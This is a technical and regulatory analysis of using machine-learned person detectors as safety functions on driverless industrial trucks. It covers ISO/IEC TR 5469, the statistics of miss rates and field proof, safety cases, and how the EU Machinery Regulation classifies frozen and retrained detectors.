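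The guide to warning systems reports 18,491 notifiable accidents with industrial trucks in Germany in 2023, seven of them fatal, but the count includes hand-operated trucks and doesn't separate driverless ones. Without the number of trucks in each group, comparing those seven deaths in one year with the seven in 26 years in the United States can't show whether driverless trucks are safer.

The record is therefore compatible with keeping learned control separate from safety control, but it doesn't test that design. None of the studies compares trucks with and without this separation, or counts how many trucks had a learned component. The cases with enough detail support the narrower conclusion that safety systems need to cover more of the space around the truck and control restarts better.

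A study for the European Commission may improve the data. The contractor CSIL is analyzing accidents with high-risk machinery, according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April. CSIL is combining data from member states and EU statistics with interviews and questionnaires to manufacturers and notified bodies. The national data are inconsistent and short on detail. The minutes don't mention driverless trucks. The Commission planned to present the report at the group's next meeting, tentatively set for 22 October 2026.

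At the April meeting, industry representatives and member states wanted the study to establish the root cause of each accident, especially whether the machine was at fault. For a truck whose camera uses learned perception, this requires a record of what the camera reported and what the safety controller did. AUVA recommends that trucks and fleet controllers store such events for at least seven days, so the data may be gone if an investigator arrives in the second week. DGUV wants a timestamp on all the data behind each decision.

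## Learned perception used as the safety function

A camera with a trained model might detect a worker who leans out of a rack above the scan plane. If the manufacturer relies on that camera to stop the truck, nothing else corrects the model when it overlooks someone. The manufacturer has to show that the model overlooks people rarely enough, and the usual scanner tests don't help much with that. A tester can put a cylinder at the edge of a protective field and see whether the truck stops, but no set of cylinders represents all the people a camera might mistake for background.

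### No complete specification of a person

An engineer can fully specify a scanner's task, for example detecting a 70 mm cylinder of a given reflectivity anywhere in its protective field. By contrast, the requirement to "detect every person" leaves open what a person may look like. The main international document on this problem is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). In it, ISO/IEC ask how anyone could define every possible case, such as a person in a wheelchair, for a system meant to detect all pedestrians on a road.

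In machine learning, the choice of training data replaces the specification. Nobody writes down that a person in a wheelchair counts as a person, so a tester has no such requirement to trace to a piece of the program and then to a test. A model can't learn what is missing from its data, and ISO/IEC add that it will probably learn what is in the data, "but not always perfectly".

Retraining a perception model to fix one weakness can create another. If developers add 5,000 images of crouching people to the training set, retraining also changes parameters that the model uses to recognize standing people. The new version may detect more crouching people but fewer standing ones, so testers have to repeat all their tests. In conventional safety software, each protective measure usually has its own code, which a tester can check separately.

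*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a paradox. Machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, but without one the result is hard to verify. They partly address this with an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which the detector must work. Theirs covers lighting, dust, temperature, the layout of the hall and the people in it, who walk at up to 1.6 m/s. The description gives testers a list of conditions to cover and lets installers recognize sites where the tests don't apply. But it doesn't define what a person looks like, and Kurzidem and colleagues expect to extend it whenever tests show that a condition they had thought irrelevant matters.

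A frozen model's errors depend on its input. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that if a model misclassifies one training example, it may also misclassify a whole group of similar inputs. It may therefore miss a worker in a silver fire suit all day while detecting a colleague in overalls every time. ISO/IEC warn that classifiers often produce wrong answers with high confidence, so the model's confidence score may not reveal these errors.

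### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 describes methods and risks but doesn't set requirements. It classifies uses of AI by how close the AI is to the safety function and how well engineers can verify it. There are six usage levels for closeness to the safety function. The truck examples in the table don't come from ISO/IEC.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a truck |
|---|---|---|
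| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, can make decisions automatically | A network that triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, can't make such decisions | A network that checks the camera for dirt |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates the rules for switching fields |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | A tool that helps to develop a diagnostic display |
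| C | Outside the safety function but with an indirect effect on it | A planner that affects how often the truck meets people |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model that reads pallet labels |

The answer to the second question places a technology in one of three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that together achieve the necessary properties. For Class III, ISO/IEC knew of no suitable set of methods in 2024. A single component can contain several classes, since the software libraries that run a network may be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III.

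At levels A1 to C, a Class II model must meet additional requirements, and there is no known way to justify a Class III model. Any model at these levels must also finish learning before it goes into use. At level D, existing standards are sufficient for any class, and the model may keep learning while in use. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to argue that their systems belong at level D.

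In the truck with a learned planner and a separate safety scanner, the planner is at level C unless something else limits the demand rate, meaning how often the safety system has to act. The planner can't change the scanner's settings or delay the brakes, which suggests level D, but one of ISO/IEC's examples for level C is a technique that changes the demand rate. A planner does this when it chooses a route through a busy packing area over an empty aisle. If the truck then meets ten people an hour instead of one, a hidden scanner fault is about ten times as likely to hurt someone before the next check.

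*Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues, 2021) describes such a limit for a robot that has learned to load pallets. The risk assessment has to include demand rates for the safety functions that enforce weight and size limits, and the learned strategy must not be able to exceed those rates. A truck maker could similarly cap the number of trips through the packing area, which would make level D easier to defend.

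The boundary is also unclear outside warehouses. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the prediction to operators. The paper places the model at level D because a separate, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. However, operators who act on a prediction may prevent a shutdown or cause one, so level C seems at least as appropriate.

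ISO/IEC's example of a warehouse robot is a driverless industrial truck under ISO 3691-4 whose protective stop depends on learned perception. Cameras around the truck send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to whatever is visible at each point. Conventional software turns these distances into a 3D view, checks it for safety violations, and stops the motor if it finds one. ISO/IEC place the network at level A1 and in Class II.

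This network outputs a distance, which a tester can compare with a measured one. It doesn't have to recognize people, because the truck stops for a carton just as it does for a person. A network that detects people would also be at level A1, and ISO/IEC put an automotive camera network in Class II even though they ask how to specify a pedestrian's appearance. The two networks therefore have the same classification, but the requirement for the distance network is much easier to write.

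Under Class II, the developer still has to answer questions that ISO/IEC list for the warehouse example, such as what counts as a correct output, how many training images are enough and when verification is complete. A manufacturer that cites the classification without these answers has identified the work it must do but hasn't shown that the truck has passed any assessment.

### What the sensor standards contribute

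Two existing documents help make "detect a person" measurable. IEC 61496 covers protective sensors such as safety scanners, and IEC TS 62998 covers safety-related sensors for protecting people. According to ISO/IEC, both define a detection function that developers can break down into software functions, for example by requiring a certain number of pixels or measurements to return a value within a specified tolerance. Developers can use this approach whether or not the software is learned.

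Testing with test bodies suits a network that estimates distance well. A developer can require the distance to a test body to be correct to within 5 cm on enough pixels, then test this in different light and against different backgrounds. For a network that labels people, no tolerance describes how much of a person must be visible behind a box. Even for the distance network, passing is weaker evidence than it is for a laser scanner, because the physics of a laser pulse is the same for a cylinder and a shin, while a network may have learned to judge their distances differently.

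IEC 61508, the older, general standard for functional safety, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that the standard's software part does not recommend AI for SIL 2 or above. The reasons include the difficulty of showing that the software meets its specification, is free of design faults, behaves predictably and can be tested. Personnel detection on a truck needs PL d, which covers the same range of failure rates as SIL 2, so it falls at the lowest level for which the standard does not recommend AI.

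Braband and Schäbe read the same entry more narrowly because it mentions AI together with fault correction and the next entry concerns systems that reconfigure themselves. On their reading, the entry covers control systems that reorganize themselves unpredictably after a fault, but not a frozen detector, which is a planned feature. This reading fits the wording and removes an objection to the detector, but the manufacturer still has to provide the evidence whose absence worried the standard's drafters.

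ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to go further than its predecessor, TR 5469. Part 1 sets out requirements and Part 2 gives guidance, according to DIN, the German standards body, and Part 3 contains examples of application. BSI says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. German projects to adopt Parts 1 and 2 began in February 2025, and voting on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. Kurzidem and colleagues, whose institute belongs to the working group, describe the series as promising but not yet usable.

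### A detector that missed one person in four

Kurzidem and colleagues built a person detector and measured how often it failed. Their paper is undated but cites a robot standard from 2025. In their laboratory, three ceiling cameras recorded a robot arm in color and depth from different angles. The arm was to stop when a person came near but keep moving when an automated guided vehicle did. The vehicles had their own conventional protection, which was not part of the study.

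The test set contained 2,520 images with 7,532 marked instances of people. The detector missed 1,897 of these, or about 25%. Many of the images were deliberately difficult, with people who were partly hidden or fully covered, so the figure doesn't predict how many people the detector would miss on an ordinary shift. The detector had trouble with people hidden behind something, such as a box they were carrying; with unusual poses, such as bending down to tie a shoe; and with unexpected clothing, such as protective suits.

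The researchers were aiming for PL b, which allows up to ten dangerous failures per million hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. (The limit for a truck's personnel detection is ten times stricter.) To reach it, they considered combining several images. If the detector misses a person in a share *q* of images, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the person in *n* images in a row is

qⁿ

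With *q* = 0.2518, nine images bring this down to about four in a million, which is below 10⁻⁵. Kurzidem and colleagues state that this holds only if the images are statistically independent, and the problems they list show that the images are not.

The comparison also mixes two units. The four in a million is a probability for each group of nine images, while the limit for PL b is a rate per hour. Converting one into the other requires knowing how often a person depends on the detector. At ten such encounters an hour, nine images give about 41 dangerous failures per million hours, four times the limit. Eleven images would be enough for PL b and twelve for PL d. At 30 images per second, going from nine to twelve takes a tenth of a second. It is implausible that so short a time could make a detector that misses a quarter of the people fit for a truck, and it looks possible here because the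 calculation assumes independence.

Suppose two detectors each miss 25% of the people in a test image. The first misses each person in a random quarter of the images. The second always detects three quarters of the people and never detects the rest. After nine images, the first has yet to detect about four people in a million, while the second has still missed 25%. Because their miss rates per image are identical, a developer has to follow each person through a sequence of images to tell the detectors apart. The failures at Fraunhofer resemble those of the second detector. Someone who takes five seconds to tie a shoe appears in 150 almost identical images, and if the model can't recognize the pose in the first, it will probably fail in most of the others.

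Combining images also has drawbacks. The formula holds only if one detection among the nine images stops the machine, so one false detection stops it too. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 an hour. If one image in 10,000 contains a false detection, the machine stops unnecessarily about eleven times an hour. In the worst case, the system detects the person only in the ninth image, after 0.3 s, and a truck moving at 1.5 m/s has traveled another 45 cm by then.

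### Why a second model may fail too

With two trained models, *A* and *B*, the probability that both miss a person is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where the last term is the share of *A*'s misses that *B* also misses. If each model misses 1% of people independently, both miss one person in 10,000. If *B* misses 60% of the people whom *A* missed, both miss 60 in 10,000, and the second model has prevented less than half of the failures.

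The second figure may be more accurate for two models trained on similar images. If most people in the images are standing, both models will be worse at detecting people who crouch. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a model to make errors, also show how models can share weaknesses. ISO/IEC report that these images generally cause errors in models with other designs too, so using a different network architecture doesn't by itself make two models independent.

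ISO/IEC recommend making the models differ in more ways, for example by using separate teams, training data, labeling rules and types of sensor. A developer of a person detector can start measuring this diversity by counting the people both models miss. If the first model misses 500 people in a test and the second misses 400, including 300 that the first also missed, the second model detects only 200 of the 500 people the first one missed.

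A backup that works on a different principle is usually better. Kurzidem and colleagues added conventional motion detection, which detects changes between images. It can find a person in an odd pose or a strange suit as long as the person moves, but it would miss someone lying unconscious. It also suits a fixed camera much better than one on a truck, where the whole scene appears to move. On a truck, a sensor that measures distance would complement a learned detector better.

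Another option is a monitor that stops the truck when an image looks unlike the training data. This could detect a fogged lens or an unlit hall. It is less likely to detect a crouching worker in an otherwise ordinary aisle, because nearly all of that image resembles the training data. ISO/IEC caution that simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in high-dimensional training data such as images.

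### How much driving would be enough

A manufacturer might prefer to skip these questions, run the trucks and count the misses. Suppose dangerous misses occur at random at a rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *λ*, the manufacturer needs a run without failures that is long enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

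T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For the upper limit of PL d, one dangerous failure per million hours, this gives about three million hours. A fleet of 100 trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year would need five years to reach that total, using the same model throughout. If the model missed one person during that time, the fleet would need about 4.7 million hours in total, or almost eight years.

Driving in an empty aisle provides no evidence that a truck can detect people, so encounters are a better measure than hours. If a truck has ten encounters an hour in which a person depends on it to stop, three million hours contain 30 million encounters. The manufacturer would have to show that the detector misses fewer than one person in ten million.

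It would also have to notice every miss. If a worker steps aside in time, nobody may learn that the detector missed them. A manufacturer can run the learned detector alongside a safety scanner and record each case in which only the scanner detected something. This finds many misses with little effort, but not those where the scanner also fails, such as when a worker standing outside the path leans into it above the scan plane. To find those, someone has to review video or stage the encounters.

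The formula also treats the 30 million encounters as independent, and in practice they involve the same people over and over. If 2,000 workers account for all of them, each worker appears 15,000 times, often in the same clothes and the same aisle. Survey statisticians use a simple correction for such groups. If *N* is the number of encounters, *m* the number per worker and *ρ* the correlation between encounters with the same worker, the effective number of independent encounters is roughly

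N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Even with a correlation of 0.01, the 30 million encounters provide only as much evidence as about 200,000 independent ones. A run without a miss would then show only that the detector misses fewer than about one person in 67,000. This calculation is rough, and nobody knows the right correlation for a given warehouse.

The trial also can't test conditions that never occur during it. Five years of data from warehouses where nobody wears a fire suit contain no evidence about fire suits, however many encounters the data include. ISO/IEC therefore treat the similarity between test data and real use as a key assumption behind any confidence interval for a learned system. They suggest including rare but dangerous events in the test data more often than they occur naturally.

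Rare events can dominate the total. If a share *wᵢ* of encounters belongs to group *i*, and the detector misses a share *pᵢ* of that group, the overall miss rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Suppose the detector misses one in 100 million upright people and one in 10,000 crouching people. If people are crouching in 1% of encounters and upright in the rest, it misses about one person in a million overall, and 99% of those it misses are crouching. At a site where people crouch in 5% of encounters, because the lowest shelves hold the most popular goods, the same model's miss rate is about five times as high.

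Braband and Schäbe give similar figures for proving a system through use, requiring three million hours without failure for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. Their SIL 1 figure is ten times stricter than the formula above, which would require only 300,000 hours for the SIL 1 limit of ten failures per million hours. They report that this many hours are hard to accumulate in practice, and conclude that assessors have to examine the model itself.

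### Whether misses belong in the failure budget

All these calculations compare failures to detect people with limits that engineers developed for hardware failures, and experts disagree about whether this comparison makes sense. A laser scanner's performance level does not count such missed detections.

Braband, of the railway supplier Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the test house TÜV Rheinland, propose counting a learned system's errors toward the limit on dangerous random failures. PL d allows one such failure per million hours. If a truck's hardware accounts for 0.2, that leaves 0.8 for the model. If the truck encounters ten people an hour, the model may miss at most one in 12.5 million. This would prevent a manufacturer from claiming PL d for a camera with excellent electronics but poor recognition.

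Braband and Schäbe justify this by treating a trained model as a statistical one, and illustrate it with a system that sorts objects into two groups according to a single number. The same calculation applies to a detector. Suppose it gives each object a score, and the truck stops if the score is above 4.8. If people's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the detector misses one person in ten million. But if 1% of people, say those who are crouching, score 6 on average, it misses more than one person in 1,000. That is over ten thousand times as many, and a developer who had tested only upright people would not discover it. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the true distribution is known, an assumption that would need justification in practice.

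The main objection is that a frozen model's misses are systematic failures, and the standards do not assign rates to systematic failures. On this view, saying that a model fails once in a million hours is like giving a failure rate for a program with the wrong speed limit coded into it.

Mattiuzzo and colleagues, from Germany's occupational safety institutions, think the traditional assumption that only hardware fails at random and software errors are always systematic no longer works for most machine learning. A model may follow a rule that doesn't match the developers' goal even though nobody made a programming error. ISO/IEC consider it relatively new to extend assumptions about random hardware failures to a system's operating environment.

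A miss rate is useful even if each miss is systematic, because people's postures, clothing and positions vary in partly random ways. But the rate depends on both the model and the site, as the crouching workers show, while a transistor's failure rate is much the same in any warehouse with a similar climate. It therefore seems better to report the miss rate and the hardware failure rate separately, and to give the miss rate only with the conditions under which it was measured. A combined figure would seem to apply wherever the truck is used.

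### 3D cameras and what a certificate covers

3D cameras can work without a trained model. Some calculate distance from the difference between two or more views, and others from the time light takes to return. Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe a monitoring system whose software combines images from three separate sensors into a 3D view of a danger zone and triggers a safe stop when an object enters. The software is complex, but engineers specified its rules, so assessors can use established methods. Such a system detects a person above a scanner's plane without having to classify the object as a person.

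A certificate for this kind of camera provides little evidence about a model that someone later runs on its images. If a truck maker uses a certified 3D camera with software that ignores anything it doesn't recognize as a person, the distances may still be reliable, but the decision to keep driving depends on the model. The warehouse truck in TR 5469 is an intermediate case because it outputs a distance but uses a trained network to produce it. A buyer therefore can't tell which kind of evidence to ask for just from "3D" and "AI" on a data sheet.

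A useful certificate for a learned detector has to identify the safety function, the performance level, the body that examined it and the exact version of the model. It also has to define the conditions it covers, including distances, lighting, clothing and postures. Without these details, "PL d" could refer to only the electronics, or to a conventional scanner in the same housing. The buyer should also check whether the certificate covers people who are crouching, lying down or partly hidden, because the detector at Fraunhofer failed in these cases.

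The available accounts suggest caution about such claims. Kurzidem and colleagues write that technical and legal challenges prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) reports that some learned applications already run in machinery as assistance functions and could eventually qualify as safety functions.

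### Safety cases and the AMLAS method

When no standard defines a sufficient test, a manufacturer can still make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument is usually a tree. The top claim is that the system is safe, the claims below support it, and the lowest ones rest on evidence such as test results. For each step, the manufacturer explains why the lower claims are enough and which assumptions this requires.

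For the truck in the budget example, the top claim might be that the truck is acceptably safe in warehouses that match a written description. It rests on two lower claims, that the detector misses fewer than one person in 12.5 million encounters and that the truck stops in time whenever the detector reports someone. The step from these claims to the top one assumes ten encounters an hour. If a customer's packing area produces forty, the argument no longer holds there, even with the same detector. A list of passed tests could easily omit this dependence.

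AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a popular method for building such arguments. Wolny and colleagues describe it as combining patterns for safety cases with a process for gathering the evidence while developers build the model. This timing is useful because some evidence is hard to recover later. For example, a developer who did not record how annotators treated half-hidden people can't easily show afterward that the labels were consistent.

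AMLAS breaks the claim that a system is sufficiently safe into narrower claims, such as that the training data are of sufficient quality and that the model is sufficiently correct. When Kläs and colleagues applied the method, they found that these claims depend on each other, according to a summary by Wolny and colleagues. How good the data must be depends on how well the model copes with gaps in them, and how correct the model must be depends on which errors the rest of the system can catch. An assessor therefore can't finish checking one branch of the argument before moving on to the next, although making this possible is the main reason to arrange the argument as a tree.

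Quantifying claims helps with some of this. An assessor can check the claim "the detector missed none of 300,000 crouching people in staged tests" on its own, but not the claim "the data contain enough crouching people." Someone still has to decide whether 300,000 staged encounters resemble real ones, so Kläs and colleagues proposed a different structure that uses complementary criteria for accepting risk.

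Safety cases are well established in the car industry. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, treats the safety case as a key deliverable, and UL 4600 sets criteria for judging whether one is complete. Wolny and colleagues write that safety cases are rare in machinery manufacturing, and they found no detailed published example for AI in machinery. ISO/IEC TR 5469 mentions an assurance case as one way to present the overall argument but doesn't explain how to build one, so Wolny and colleagues slightly overstate when they write that it doesn't consider safety cases.

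The rarity is understandable, because a manufacturer with a learned detector has to supply much of the safety reasoning itself, and its engineers and assessors may never have worked with a safety case. A manufacturer that follows a type-C standard such as ISO 3691-4 doesn't need to argue from first principles that its scanner and brakes make the truck safe, because the standard's committee has already decided which measures are enough. Wolny and colleagues warn that following the existing guidance hardly guarantees that the argument will be strong or that a notified body will accept it. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for the value of safety cases, but note that the same is true of many methods in software engineering.

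They propose developing a public example for an autonomous machine, in which companies and researchers could challenge each step of the argument. They also discuss introducing products gradually. A manufacturer would start with a few machines under human supervision, collect data on the assumptions in its safety case, and reduce the supervision as the argument grows stronger. On a driverless truck, the safety scanner could provide part of this supervision. The truck would keep its conventional speed limits and protective fields while the learned detector ran alongside them, and the manufacturer would rely on the detector only in situations where the evidence had become strong enough. The manufacturer would still need staged tests or human observers for people the scanner can't detect.

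## Learning and software changes after approval

Manufacturers usually want to change a learned detector soon after they have enough evidence to rely on it. Their engineers collect images of the people the detector missed, retrain the model and prepare to send the new version to every truck. But the evidence is about the old version, and retraining can make a model worse at something it used to do well. How closely outsiders examine the new version depends on whether the truck has already been sold, who makes the change and how the law classifies the detector.

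### What a certificate covers

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a type-examination certificate covers one type of product and is valid for at most five years, and the manufacturer declares that every unit it makes matches that type. A laser scanner's type includes its optical design, circuits and program. A learned detector's type has to include its parameters too, because a detector can miss a person in an image where another with the same code but different parameters detects one.

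The manufacturer must tell the notified body about any modification that may affect conformity, and each one needs an addition to the certificate. Monthly retraining could therefore require 60 additions in five years. A fleet of 100 trucks, each running 6,000 hours a year, would accumulate only 50,000 hours on each version. Supporting PL d by driving alone would take three million failure-free hours, 60 times as many.

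A model that never changes can also lose its certificate. The notified body must follow the state of the art and decide whether advances require a new investigation. If it concludes that the certificate is no longer valid, it withdraws the certificate, and the manufacturer must stop placing the product on the market.

Full quality assurance, the other main route, seems to suit frequent retraining better. The notified body approves the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing, audits it periodically and may make unannounced visits. The manufacturer must report intended changes to this system, but if the system sets out how engineers test each retrained model and when they must reject one, a new model need not change it. The drawback is that a retrained model may be running on the robots before anyone outside the company has examined it.

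### Substantial modification

The Regulation treats some changes to a truck already in use as substantial modifications. As with taught routes, a physical or digital change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it adds to the risk, and the added risk requires either protective devices that alter the safety control system or measures to ensure stability or strength.

Anyone who makes such a change in the course of business becomes the new manufacturer and must assess conformity again, involve a notified body where Annex I requires one, and declare on their own responsibility that the machine complies. If the change affects the safety of only one machine in a linked system, these obligations cover only that machine. Importers and distributors count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the change isn't substantial.

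Suppose a warehouse owner fits cameras with learned perception software to trucks bought in 2022. If the cameras can only slow the trucks down, they should not increase any risk, so the change isn't substantial. If the owner also raises the top speed from 1.2 to 2 m/s and connects the cameras to the safety controller to compensate, the higher speed increases a risk and requires a protective device that changes the safety control system. Unless the original manufacturer had planned for this, the change is substantial and the owner becomes the manufacturer of the modified trucks.

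### Retraining, new maps and remote updates

Software updates were among the reasons for the new law. The explanatory text in a marked-up version of the draft Regulation, hosted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022), lists as concerns how updates affect a machine's behavior after sale and whether manufacturers can carry out a full risk assessment of machine learning.

The definition doesn't mention retraining, maps or updates by name. Applied to typical cases, its wording suggests the following answers.

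| Change to a truck in use | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the detector every month, as planned at the time of sale | Probably not | The manufacturer planned it |
| A customer retrains the detector without the manufacturer's involvement, and it misses more people | Unclear | The risk increases, but the remedy may be to restore the old model |
| A customer maps a new hall with a flat floor | No | Mapping is part of the intended use |
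| A customer maps a ramp that is too steep for the truck, which then needs extra stability measures | Yes, if unforeseen | The added risk requires stability measures |
| A remote update changes the colors on the display | No | It doesn't affect safety |
| A software company's remote update raises the top speed, so the truck needs another scanner | Yes, if unforeseen | The added risk requires a change to the safety control system |

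The definition fits software badly in two ways. First, it is unclear what the manufacturer has to foresee. A manufacturer that announces "regular updates" has foreseen that there will be updates, but not that one of them will make the detector worse at recognizing people in rain jackets. If announcing updates were enough, no update from the manufacturer could be a substantial modification. It makes more sense to treat a change as foreseen only if the original risk assessment covered its effects. The Regulation's general principles support this reading, since they require the risk assessment to include hazards that are foreseeable as an intended evolution of the machine's behavior.

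The second problem is that a change counts as substantial only if it requires new protective devices or stability measures. This test works for a faster motor or a longer fork. But when a retrained detector misses twice as many people, the obvious remedy is to restore the earlier model, which adds no device. On a literal reading, the most dangerous kind of software change might therefore not be substantial.

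A change that isn't substantial can still be unlawful. The rule against hazardous modifications during a learning phase applies to the truck's design whether or not a change makes someone a new manufacturer. A manufacturer must also correct, withdraw or recall a product it has reason to believe doesn't conform.

### Which detectors need a notified body

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the products that need more than the manufacturer's ordinary self-assessment. In Part A, the stricter list, item 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Item 6 covers machinery with such systems built in, "in respect only of those systems". In both cases the manufacturer must involve a notified body, even if it has followed every available standard.

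Part B includes protective devices designed to detect people, and logic units that ensure safety functions. As under the old Directive, manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if they have followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

Under the Regulation, the European Commission assigns a product to Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Both conditions would be good reasons to examine a learned person detector closely, whether or not it keeps learning.

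Part B seems to keep the Directive's gap for detectors that a truck maker develops for its own trucks. Item 6 mentions built-in self-evolving systems, but Part B's entry on person-detecting devices doesn't mention built-in ones. Wolny and colleagues suggest that machinery with built-in devices of the Part B kind may also need a notified body. The wording makes it seem more likely that a truck maker can still declare conformity for a built-in detector without one, unless the detector falls under item 6, which depends on what "self-evolving" means.

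### Two readings of "self-evolving behaviour"

The Regulation does not define the phrase. Wolny and colleagues, who include researchers at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, hold that it covers only systems that continue to develop or learn after they are placed on the market or put into operation, which excludes frozen models. Tobias Mahler, a legal scholar at the University of Oslo, also takes the phrase to mean self-learning. His *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024) describes a robot whose learned behavior might go beyond what the original risk assessment covered.

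The testing company Intertek (2025) argues for a broader reading that covers any system whose behavior came from learning, regardless of when the learning took place. Under this reading, a network whose parameters were fixed after training would still count, because it responds to patterns it has never encountered and is less predictable than a conventional program. Intertek acknowledges that the vast majority of deployed models are of this kind, so its reading would send far more products to notified bodies.

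Intertek has a commercial interest in this conclusion. A business director wrote its article, and the same page promotes the company's AI assurance program and its services for the Machinery Regulation. The article refers to "expert interpretations" without naming any experts. The argument could still be right, but these are reasons to judge it by the wording and purpose of the law rather than by Intertek's experience as a test house.

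The Regulation's wording favors Wolny and colleagues' interpretation. Its general principles refer to evolution over the machine's life, and a frozen detector's behavior evolves during training but has stopped evolving by the time the product is sold. Intertek's point about new patterns is also too broad, because it would apply to a laser scanner, which responds correctly to objects nobody tested it on but which no one would call self-evolving.

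The purpose of the law gives Intertek's view more support. According to Mahler, Recital 54 justifies the stricter rules by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen detector depends on data and is opaque, just like one that keeps learning. Under the narrow reading, items 5 and 6 would also cover few products, because the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 calls for models in safety functions to finish learning before use. However, that report appeared a year after the Regulation, so it is weak evidence of what the legislators intended. The committee drafting the next edition of ISO 3691-4 gives artificial intelligence in general as an example of self-evolving behaviour or logic, which is closer to Intertek's view.

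On balance, the narrow reading is the better account of the text, but it isn't safe enough to build a product plan on.

### Four detectors under both readings

The choice of reading matters a great deal for some detectors but not at all for others. Suppose all four detectors below can trigger the protective stop, so each is part of a safety function.

| Detector | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
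|---|---|---|
| Frozen, sold separately | Part B: notified body needed unless harmonised standards cover all requirements | Part A: notified body always needed |
| Frozen, built into the maker's own truck | Probably no notified body | Part A, for the detector only |
| Retrained monthly by the manufacturer | Disputed | Part A |
| Adapts its parameters on site | Part A | Part A |

For the separately sold detector, both readings require assessment by a notified body until a harmonised standard covers learned person detection. After that, their requirements will differ. For the built-in detector, they already differ. Under the narrow reading, the company that trained the model may also be the only one to assess it.

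That company could not easily get certified as a precaution. The Regulation prescribes self-assessment for products outside Annex I, so a truck maker that accepts the narrow reading has no formal route to an EU type-examination certificate for a built-in detector. It can pay a test house for a voluntary assessment, but if a court later adopts the broad reading, it will have sold the truck without completing a mandatory step.

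Monthly retraining shows a weakness in the narrow reading. "Self-evolving" seems the wrong word for a truck whose model stays frozen until engineers decide to replace it, but Wolny and colleagues refer to systems that develop further after they are placed on the market, and a worker who meets the same truck every day would notice its behavior changing each month. If trucks automatically sent their images to a server, and the server retrained and installed the model without human review, it would be hard to call the system frozen just because the computing took place elsewhere. A sensible dividing line is whether a person has to test and release each version before trucks use it.

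The detector that adapts on site falls under Part A on either reading. It would be hard for a notified body to certify, because after a week in the warehouse its parameters would differ from those examined in the laboratory. The notified body would need a limit on how far the parameters can move and evidence that every version of the detector within that limit is good enough.

### Task limits, records and correction

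The second list in section 1.2.1 of Annex III adds three duties for control systems with self-evolving behaviour or logic that operate with varying levels of autonomy. This wording is broader than Annex I's because it is not limited to machine learning or safety functions. It would cover a route planner that keeps learning, even if a conventional scanner protects people and no notified body is involved.

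First, the control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Task and movement space are separate limits. A truck that learns to clear its path by pushing pallets aside with its forks may stay inside the permitted hall and still go beyond its task of carrying them.

Mahler points out that users, not manufacturers, often decide what a robot does and where, and change these decisions frequently. A software update or a new arm may also require a larger space. Mahler expects standards to work out the details. For a driverless truck, the manufacturer could fix outer limits, such as the maximum speed, load and slope, and let the customer choose halls and tasks within them. An independent controller can then enforce these limits regardless of what the planner has learned.

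Second, it must be possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and to keep the data for one year. The Regulation does not specify how detailed the data must be. If a truck's camera takes 30 images per second for 6,000 hours a year, it produces 648 million images, which would fill about 65 terabytes at 100 kilobytes each. Storing only the detector's output, at perhaps 200 bytes per image, would take about 130 gigabytes.

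The smaller record is affordable but leaves out the images, which are the most important evidence. When a detector misses someone, its output is the same as for an empty aisle, so an investigator needs the image to tell the two apart. A manufacturer could store the outputs continuously and keep images only from around emergency stops, collisions and disagreements between the detector and another sensor. These images can identify workers, and Mahler notes that EU data protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data.

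The records serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose learned emergency brake fails to recognize a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. Neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, and the one-year rule would not give them access to one. Under the narrow reading, the rule would not apply to the brake at all if it used a frozen model.

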